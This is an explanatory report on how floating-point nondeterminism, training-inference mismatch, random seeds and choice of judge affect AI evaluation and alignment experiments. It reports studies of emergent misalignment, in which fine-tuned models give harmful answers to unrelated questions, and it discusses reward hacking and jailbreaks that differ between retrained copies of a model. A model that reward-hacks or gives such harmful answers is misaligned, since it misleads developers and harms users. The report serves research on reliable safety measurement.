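CertiSum's slowdown is larger because it provides more than repeatability on the same machines, and because it is measured against ordinary 4-bit training, which is already fast. On the larger inputs tested, CertiSum was still as fast as ordinary BF16 training or up to 1.24 times faster. With smaller inputs and each layer split across several GPUs, it took 5–36% longer than BF16. The slowdown also depends on the data. Switching from web text to source code made a CertiSum step 16–22% longer, mostly because the software had to check and recompute more results, while step times for the ordinary versions hardly changed.

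### What DeepSeek claims

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on its own model, describes an attempt to make the same computation give identical bits in pre-training, later training and everyday use. The report claims "end-to-end, bitwise batch-invariant, and deterministic kernels with minimal performance overhead". Batch-invariant means that the result for one piece of text doesn't depend on what else the chip processes with it, which matters mainly when the model generates answers.

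Yang, Deng and colleagues describe several of the changes this required. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own, because NVIDIA's chooses kernels according to batch size. In the backward pass, each processor writes to a separate area of memory, and the software adds up these areas in a fixed order, which avoids atomic additions to a shared total. The compiler also avoids shortcuts that would change the rounding.

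These measures address real causes of nondeterminism, and the description is specific enough to make the claim credible. But Yang, Deng and colleagues call the whole training system deterministic, which goes slightly further than DeepSeek's own statement about kernels. A run with deterministic kernels can still diverge because of the all-reduce or an imperfect restart. Comparing an interrupted run with an uninterrupted one, bit for bit, would test the broader claim directly.

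## How does the inference software change test scores and reinforcement learning?

Inference means running a trained model to generate text. Researchers usually do this with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, because training software generates text too slowly. An engine can give different answers to the same prompt even with identical weights and no deliberate randomness, so a test score depends partly on how the engine ran. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers generated by an engine, so the engine's rounding can also affect the weights.

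### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

The same weights and prompt often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the engine always takes the most probable token and the answer should not vary. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers, according to a summary in the OpenAI forum thread *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

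Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the forward pass, the only pass inference needs, normally adds its numbers in a fixed order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time. A common explanation for nondeterministic inference, that a GPU's processors add up their results in an unpredictable order, therefore doesn't normally apply. The order can vary in the backward pass of attention.

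The lab traces the differences to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to use a GPU efficiently. With 200 requests, each of the GPU's processors has enough work if it computes whole sums by itself. With one request, that method would leave many processors idle, so the software may split each long sum between several of them and combine the partial results. The two methods round differently. Users can't see how busy the server is, so its answers look random to them, although it would repeat them exactly if it received the same group of requests. The same problem can occur on TPUs and ordinary processors.

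A rounding difference changes the text when two tokens have almost the same probability. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, the probabilities were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the engine picked "have" instead. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two runs then continued from different texts. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and two chains that diverge in this way can reach different conclusions.

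### What batch-invariant kernels cost

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three kinds of operation in the forward pass that add up long lists of numbers. These kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, so the other requests no longer affect the result. With these kernels, all the answers in the lab's test were identical.

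Batch-invariant kernels are slower partly because they leave some processors idle. Suppose a matrix multiplication produces a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, and each processor computes a 128 × 128 block of it. There are only 64 blocks, too few to occupy a GPU with more than a hundred processors. An ordinary kernel would split the sums to use the remaining processors. A batch-invariant kernel can't do this only for small batches, because the order of the additions would then depend on the batch size.

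The forum thread reports that one task took 42 seconds with the lab's kernels, about 62% longer than the usual 26 seconds. Later versions seem to have less overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the lab's work. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, measured an overhead of 10–33% for SGLang's batch-invariant kernels, using a model with 8 billion parameters on four GPUs. The two tests used different set-ups, so they don't show exactly how much the kernels improved.

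Another approach is to check the text afterwards. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-42, which generates text with ordinary fast kernels and periodically compares it with a deterministic replay. If the tokens differ, LLM-42 goes back and corrects them. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable answers.

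Batch-invariant kernels don't make outputs match when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, 30 problems from a mathematics competition, using three batch sizes on each of one, two, four and eight GPUs. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 12 different outputs for each problem across the 12 settings. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average only to 7.87. With them, outputs matched across batch sizes on one GPU and on two, but not on four or eight, so a problem could still have up to eight different outputs (1 + 1 + 3 + 3). Two GPUs are probably a special case because adding two partial results gives the same total in either order.

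Zhang and colleagues then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same tree-shaped order regardless of how many GPUs share the work. With these kernels, the model produced the same text for each problem in all 12 settings. Using them together with the batch-invariant kernels made inference take 22–63% longer than normal.

### How far scores can move

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero. In each of three number formats (BF16, FP16 and FP32), they ran every model in 12 settings, which combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and BF16 keeps 8. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points.

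| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

On four L40S GPUs, the first model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across three batch sizes. With only three scores, that means the highest and lowest were at least 23 points apart, or 7 of the 30 problems. The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for the gap between the best and worst scores.

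The number of questions explains much of the difference between the two tests. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, while each of MATH500's 500 problems is worth 0.2, so gains and losses average out better on MATH500. The generated text changed on both tests. In BF16, the first model wrote different text in different settings for 99.6% of the MATH500 problems, and the texts first diverged after about 65 tokens on average. In FP32, this happened for only 5.8% of the problems. In BF16, the length of the reasoning models' answers to the same AIME problem had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 100 to 200 for the chat models.

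Averaging many randomly sampled answers gives steadier scores. Across six settings in BF16, the first model's average AIME score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 with 64. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to limited precision, but chance in the sampling could explain it. With 480 answers (16 for each of 30 problems), sampling alone could give the average a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points (√(0.25/480)). With 64 answers per problem, scores varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which also suggests chance.

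Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for a single answer at temperature zero, although it doubles the memory and time that inference needs. They also offer LayerCast, a method that stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged.

LayerCast reduces rounding differences but does not keep the order of additions the same across GPUs. Cooper and colleagues compared seven matrix multiplications on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, and with LayerCast none gave the same bits on all three. Their own system, ReproFuse, uses the same order on every GPU, and all seven multiplications gave identical bits. It also generated text 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. However, it covers only the multiplications by the model's weights, so attention could still differ between types of GPU.

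### Which safety measurements are most exposed

These experiments used mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions and did not test for refusals or deception. Their results still suggest which safety measurements need the most care.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how a token's probability changes when different requests share the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar for all four models tested. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99.9%, rounding is very unlikely to change it, but a model that is evenly split between refusing and complying could do either. Researchers can therefore record the token probabilities in one run to see which answers rounding could easily change.

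The longer a model reasons, the more likely it is that rounding differences will change a token. Suppose researchers test a reasoning model for deception in 30 long scenarios, generating one answer to each at temperature zero. This test is similar to AIME in length and number of questions, so a different batch size could plausibly change the outcome of several scenarios. Sampling several answers to each scenario at a temperature above zero would give a more reliable estimate of how often the model deceives.

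AI agents, which act through software tools, are vulnerable for the same reason. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that asks a question in one run, checks the customer's account in another and refers the case to a person in a third. Once the actions differ, the agent receives different information. Fixing the seed usually can't prevent this on a commercial service, because the service's users don't control the batch or the hardware.

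A small change can also matter when a rate is close to a threshold. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it gives harmful answers to at most 25 of 500 requests. Changing the batch size alters the verdict on 10 requests, each equally likely to go either way. The total would then typically move by about three (√10), so a model that passes with 24 harmful answers could fail with 27. (These figures are hypothetical.)

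The same change of three answers would hardly affect the result of the customer-service experiment, where fine-tuning raised the number of harmful answers from 10 to 45. Short answers with high token probabilities are also fairly robust to changes in inference software, as are averages over many randomly sampled answers. Rescoring saved answers with a fixed program isn't affected.

Researchers should check that the prompts were identical before attributing differences in answers to the hardware. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone increased the share of prompts with diverging answers by up to 37.6 percentage points.

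### Two probabilities for the same token

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. An inference engine normally generates the answers, and separate training software computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they use different kernels and often split the model across different numbers of GPUs. They therefore compute slightly different probabilities. Let p be the probability that the training software computes for a token, given the preceding text, and let q be the probability that the engine used when it generated the token. Their ratio is

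w = p / q

Without any mismatch, w would be exactly 1 for every token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the engine began a sentence with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs agreed closely on most of these tokens, but the training software would have put a colon and a line break after "states". In a separate training run, the average difference was small, but for a few tokens the logarithms of p and q differed by nearly 1, which means one probability was about 2.7 times the other.

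For a whole answer with T tokens, the ratios multiply:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

If p were 0.1% lower than q for every token, W would be about 0.37 after 1,000 tokens (0.999^1,000) and about 0.00005 after 10,000. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If each w is typically off by 1% in a random direction, the error in W is about 10% after 100 tokens. After 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of W has a standard deviation of 1 (0.01 × √10,000), so the probabilities the two programs give the answer can easily differ by a factor of 2.7.

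The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models because rounding can make the two programs send a token to different experts (*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Why training is no longer exactly on-policy

In on-policy training, the model learns from answers drawn from its own current probabilities. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of log p, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer, and averages the results. This average points in the direction that increases the expected reward only if the answers appear with probability p, but the inference engine generates them with probability q, which can differ from p.

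A small example shows the effect. Suppose only two answers are possible, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1, so the model has no reason to prefer either. The training software gives each answer a probability of 50%. Each A in the batch then pushes the model's score for A up by 0.5, and each B pushes it down by 0.5. If the engine generates A 52% of the time, the average push is

0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02

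The model learns to prefer A even though A is no better. Many systems subtract the average reward first, which prevents this preference in the example. When rewards differ, the update can still have the wrong size or direction.

Other methods, such as PPO and its variant GRPO, make several updates from the same set of answers. They divide each token's probability under the updated weights by its probability under the old ones, and limit the effect of tokens whose ratio has moved too far from 1. The old probability can come from the training software or the inference engine. If the training software recalculates it, the ratio reflects only the change in the weights. If it comes from the engine, the ratio also includes the mismatch between the two programs, and the limit applies to that mismatch as though it were a change in the weights.

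### What happens to the reward

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, an inference engine for isolating the effect of the mismatch. VeXact uses the same model code and the same deterministic, batch-invariant kernels as the training software, and gives exactly the same probabilities. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues used their own kernels for a similar comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

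| Experiment | Measure | With mismatch | Without mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeXact, 30B mixture-of-experts model, REINFORCE | Score on AIME 2024 | Fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | 0.534 |
| VeXact, 1.7B model, GRPO, training software recalculates old probabilities | Training reward | Fell to almost 0 | About 0.93 |
| VeXact, 1.7B model, GRPO, old probabilities from the engine | Training reward | Fell to about 0.4 | About 0.93 |
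| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B model, GRPO | Accuracy on GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The 30-billion-parameter model improved for 280 steps with vLLM before its scores began to fall, so a short experiment could have missed the problem. In the first GRPO comparison, the reward dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed after about 1,600 steps. As a warning sign, engineers often monitor an estimate of how far the updates have moved the model's probabilities, but it stayed close to the healthy run's estimate for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

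Taking the old probabilities from the engine also failed, even though the engine used them to generate the answers. According to the paper, this is because the gradient still comes from the training software. The update improves the model as that software computes it, but some of the improvement disappears when the engine runs the new weights. In the first 10 steps of a test on GSM8K, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one implied by the reward, compared with none when using VeXact.

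Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect with the same model, Qwen3-1.7B. Their ordinary run learned less than the run without mismatch but still reached an accuracy of 0.60. Batch-invariant kernels alone raised this to 0.68. The two studies used different problems and hardware, so a mismatch that destroys one run may only slow another. Together they are good evidence that the mismatch can harm training, but they tested only mathematics tasks and models with up to 30 billion parameters.

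### How the remedies compare

Importance correction leaves both programs as they are and multiplies each token's contribution to the update by w. In the example with two answers, A gets a weight of 0.50/0.52 and B a weight of 0.50/0.48, which makes the average push zero again. But if q is much smaller than p, w becomes very large and one token can dominate the update. *QaRL* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. Truncated importance sampling caps w. With a cap of 2, a token with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 gets a weight of 2 instead of 5. Masked importance sampling discards samples whose ratio is too large.

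Correcting each token separately is also incomplete. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that w corrects for how likely the model is to choose a token after a given text, but not for how likely it was to produce that text. Suppose the training software assigns the first word of an answer half the probability that the engine does, and both assign the same probability to every later word. The later words then have w = 1 and get full weight, although the whole answer should get only half.

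Weighting the whole answer by W solves that problem but makes the updates noisier, because W varies widely for long answers. In the earlier case with random errors of 1% and 10,000 tokens, 100 weighted answers carry about as much information as 37 unweighted ones (100/e), by a standard estimate. Still, the VeXact experiments identified a combination of existing corrections whose results stayed close to those of the run without mismatch.

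More precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch itself. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues that replaces BF16 with FP16. FP16 has three more binary digits of precision, which makes rounding errors about eight times smaller. Yuan and colleagues' inference tests show a similar benefit. For their first model on A100 GPUs, the probability of the chosen token on AIME varied about one-sixth as much in FP16 as in BF16. But FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers, so training needs a loss scaler to protect small gradients. FP32 would reduce the errors further, but generating the answers would take about twice as long.

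For mixture-of-experts models, engineers can also replay the expert routing. The inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training software uses the same ones. This prevents the large jumps that occur when the two programs choose different experts, but rounding differences remain inside the experts and in the attention layers. The training software also computes gradients with some tokens routed to experts it would not have selected.

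Bit-identical engines remove the mismatch, so the training software doesn't have to correct for it. They are also the best tool for diagnosis, because if a run still collapses with p = q for every token, the mismatch can't be the cause. The main disadvantages are slower inference and the work of keeping the two programs' results identical whenever engineers change either one. Importance correction is easier to add to an existing system, but engineers have to choose the ceilings and cut-offs, and a poor choice could have effects on training that are hard to distinguish from those of the mismatch.

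### Is there a link to reward hacking?

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The VeXact paper lists reward hacking and the mismatch as separate possible causes of a collapse in training. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the mismatch makes reward hacking, or any other unsafe behaviour, more common.

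The mismatch also looks different from reward hacking, because it lowered the reward in the VeXact experiments, whereas a model that hacks its reward keeps the reward high. The mismatch could still distort a study of reward hacking. Suppose a team trains ten models normally and ten with a penalty for suspicious shortcuts, and the second group hacks less often. If the penalty also makes the answers longer, the mismatch over a whole answer will tend to grow, and those models may learn less. They might then hack less often only because they haven't learned how.

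The team could check this by training both groups again with a bit-identical engine. If the second group still hacks less, the mismatch doesn't explain the difference. A first step that would take less compute is to record w for every token in the existing runs and compare the two groups. If w is equally close to 1 in both groups and their answers are about the same length, the mismatch is a less likely explanation.

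## How much do the results of alignment experiments change when training is repeated?

Few teams can afford to train a large model twice, so most of the evidence on repeated training comes from fine-tuning and from small models. In these studies, a large effect usually keeps its direction when the random seed changes, but its size can change by several percentage points. Small effects sometimes reverse direction. Changing the test, such as by using a different judge, can affect the results more than changing the seed.

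### Harmless fine-tuning with five seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a real version of the customer-service experiment. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every saved model 440 unsafe requests, and another language model judged whether each answer helped with the request.

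Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so this finding doesn't depend on the choice of seed, though the size of the increase does. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through Dolly helped with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Part of that gap comes from randomness in how the models chose their words during the test. With 440 requests, this randomness gives each score a standard deviation of at most about 2 points (√(0.78 × 0.22 / 440)), and five such scores would typically span less than 5 points. A span of 9 points suggests a total standard deviation of about 4, so the seeds probably contributed more than the sampling. But this gap was the largest of many comparisons, so it overstates the usual spread.

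Temperature had a smaller effect. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team using only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Suppose a team trains K models with different seeds and collects m answers from each. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the true rate of harmful answers between runs, and σ_s the standard deviation of a single answer within a run. If the runs and answers are independent, the average over all the answers has the variance

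Var = σ_b²/K + σ_s²/(Km)

For yes-or-no answers, σ_s² is p(1 − p), where p is the rate of harmful answers. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses p(1 − p)/m for the variance within a run.

Extra prompts reduce only the sampling term, because σ_b²/K doesn't contain m. The next table assumes that p is 20% and that runs differ with a standard deviation of 8 points. (These figures are hypothetical.)

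| Models trained | Answers per model | Total answers | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 8.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 2.6 points |

Collecting 10,000 answers from one model instead of 400 barely reduces the error, but spreading the 400 answers over ten models cuts it by more than half.

A team that trains one model per arm and counts only the sampling error will often report effects that don't exist. With 400 answers per model, it would call a difference of about 5.5 points statistically significant, but two models trained the same way would differ by more than that 63% of the time. With 10,000 answers each, the threshold falls to about 1.1 points and the false positive rate rises to 92%. The larger test correctly makes the team more confident that the two models differ, but it doesn't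 show that the treatment caused the difference.

Published error bars often leave out the variation between training runs. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on models that describe time series, states unusually clearly that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs", because each configuration was trained only once. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers varied only the seed and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote.

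Some studies that report results "across seeds" have repeated only the test, not the training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each. The seeds controlled how the models picked their words, while the weights stayed the same, so the results measure variation from sampling. The paper gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Independent sampling on 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points (√(0.25/30)), so the 15 may instead be the gap between the best and worst scores.

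When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published methods under uniform conditions, the gains that several papers had claimed from reinforcement learning were no larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. They recommend testing each model at least ten times on small benchmarks, which would make its score more reliable but wouldn't show whether retraining gives the same gain.

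### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare a treated arm with a control arm, a team needs approximately

K = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs in each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference it wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If runs differ by 8 points and the team is looking for a 10-point difference, K is 2 × 7.84 × 64/100, or about ten. In practice it needs one or two more, because it has to estimate σ from the same runs.

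With fewer runs, the team would probably miss the difference. These figures apply when the team already knows σ and collects enough answers to make the sampling error negligible.

| Runs per arm | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 points | 14% |
| 2 | 8.0 points | 24% |
| 3 | 6.5 points | 33% |
| 5 | 5.1 points | 51% |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 80% |

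The number of runs needed depends heavily on the spread between runs, so a team should measure that spread in a pilot. If it is 4 points, as Fraser and colleagues' worst case suggests, three runs per arm would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, but detecting a 5-point difference would take ten.

Using the same random seeds in both arms of an experiment can reduce the number of runs needed to detect a difference. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, compares two architectures on the same 30 seeds. If the two results for each seed have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison like this needs only half as many runs as one that uses different seeds in each arm. But the correlation could be close to zero if the treatment changes training early on, and pairing would then save few runs.

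The same study separates two further sources of variation. Some test items are harder for every model, and some are harder only for models from particular seeds. Prompts in a safety test raise the same problem. If both arms answer the same eight questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel out in the comparison, but the result may not hold for other questions, however many answers to those eight the team collects.

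Three seeds can be enough to show that a result is unreliable. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested two ways for a model to improve by learning from its own answers. One, STaR, raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points on three seeds. The other, based on majority voting, changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Someone who had run only the first seed would have seen a gain from both methods.

### Emergent misalignment and its replications

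Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Control models trained on secure code did not show the effect.

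Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) write in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of the original model's answers to eight questions were misaligned. The original researchers had chosen those questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Tennant, Timm and colleagues write in *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment* that the original study repeated the fine-tuning with ten seeds.

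Two replications on GPT-4o found the effect, but it was weaker. Tennant and colleagues trained one model and collected 30 answers to each of the eight questions. About 6% of the answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that 7.5% were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each on secure and on insecure code, using two seeds for all but one model, and had a language model score the answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in score between the two kinds of training. A positive number means insecure code made the model less aligned, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

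| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37* |

The effect was not significant in the other six models. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that two models show the effect consistently and three show it inconsistently, on only one seed. But a result that is significant on only one seed doesn't prove that the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the published p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 for the two seeds. The gap of 0.95 between the seeds is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4, so sampling error could easily explain it.

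The best evidence of a seed effect comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper counts as unaffected. Its two results have opposite signs and differ by 0.70, almost three times the standard error of the difference. Chance would produce a gap that large in about 0.5% of such comparisons, but with 11 models, the chance of at least one such gap is about 5%.

Other attempts failed more clearly. The blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the original insecure-code data. The judge marked 18% of this model's answers as misaligned, compared with 12% for a control fine-tuned on secure code and 3% for the model without fine-tuning. But more than half of the answers from both fine-tuned models were code, even when the question was how to make money quickly. Without those answers, the gap between the two models largely disappeared. Each condition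 also had only one model, so a 6-point gap would have been weak evidence anyway.

In *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, the same author trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on bad medical advice and found no misalignment in 40 answers. This rules out a large effect in that model, but not a small one. If 6% of its answers were misaligned, as in Tennant and colleagues' replication, a sample of 40 would include no misaligned ones about 8% of the time.

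### Is it the seed, the model, the method or the judge?

The seed is not the most likely reason for the lower rates on GPT-4o. One unlucky seed could explain one low result, but both replications came out far below 20%. The three studies also used different judges, with GPT-4o in the original, o4-mini in Tennant and colleagues' replication, and mainly Claude Haiku 4.5 in Schreiber and Goldstein's.

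A change of judge can have a very large effect. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* describes a test of a published model trained on risky financial advice, for which the original paper reported about 21.5% misaligned answers. The author generated 400 new answers and gave the same answers to three judges:

| Judge | Share of answers marked as misaligned |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o | 9.85% |
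| GPT-OSS | 5.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50% |

The highest rate is almost 20 times the lowest, even though the weights and the answers were identical. The drop from 21.5% to 9.85% is harder to explain, because the answers were new and the author no longer had access to the original version of the judge. Sampling alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 11 points. The author stresses that this was a small audit of one model and that it doesn't refute emergent misalignment.

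A judge can also be consistent with itself and still disagree with other judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score when Schreiber and Goldstein ran it again, but its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate. If the same judge scores both arms of an experiment, the comparison between them is more robust than the absolute rates. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which averages over three seeds, moving the judge's cut-off from 50 to 90 changed the rates, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same in all four models. The comparison becomes unreliable if one arm gives a kind of answer that the judge scores wrongly, as could have happened with the code answers.

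Results also depend on the test questions. On the original eight questions, the average alignment scores of Schreiber and Goldstein's two GPT-4o models differed by 32 points for "What is your wish?" but by only 2 for a question about a marriage. Two of the eight questions accounted for about 60% of the total difference. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that much of the disagreement over whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment came from the test, because longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate.

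Results also vary widely with the model and the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, only models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect on both seeds. When they used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became less aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the same content, from requests for advice to coding or the reverse, sharply reduced misalignment.

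Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar problem in experiments on reversing the effect. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's alignment, and the second round of risky advice no longer had much effect. However, the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Repeating the training with more seeds wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because every run would have used data with the same difference in length.

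The failed Qwen replication used two shortcuts that its author suspected had caused the failure. It stored the model's weights in 4 bits, and it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA is an unlikely cause, since Schreiber and Goldstein report that Betley and colleagues used it with the same main settings. The 4-bit weights remain a possible cause, but nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without them.

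Training length and learning rate are better supported explanations. In Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment until after step 12 of 40 with one seed and after step 24 with the other. A team that stopped at step 20 could therefore have found the effect with one seed and missed it with the other. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

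*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some evidence that training runs can be more alike than they look. Models trained with different learning-rate schedules seemed to differ in how misaligned they were, but the largest difference shrank steadily as the researchers collected more answers, so much of the apparent variation between runs in this experiment was sampling error.

Researchers can disagree about what a result means even when it replicates. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that a retrained GPT-4o had lost some of its later training and gone back to imitating human text. In a reply, the original team pointed out that the models trained on secure code had also become less coherent, and that the important comparison is with those models. The replication compared the model trained on insecure code only with the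 original GPT-4o, so it can't show whether other fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

### Repeating the original training

Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same weights, so comparing them can't show how much the original training contributes to variation in results. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. The seed changed the initial weights and how the software shuffled and grouped the training text.

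Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but the models often gave different answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four options, two models gave different answers to about 37% of the questions. The corrupted and reseeded models in Ma and colleagues' experiments also gave different answers but had similar accuracy.

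Two models with the same safety score, such as a 5% failure rate on harmful requests, could fail on different requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports such differences for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If a developer fixed every jailbreak found in one copy of a model, a retrained copy could still be vulnerable to others.

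Only two of the 50 PolyPythias runs were outliers in accuracy, and both were 410-million-parameter models with loss spikes. Ten seeds were enough to show that these runs were unusual, but a team that trained with only one seed could have mistaken either for a typical model. Scores on gender-bias tests varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable tests.

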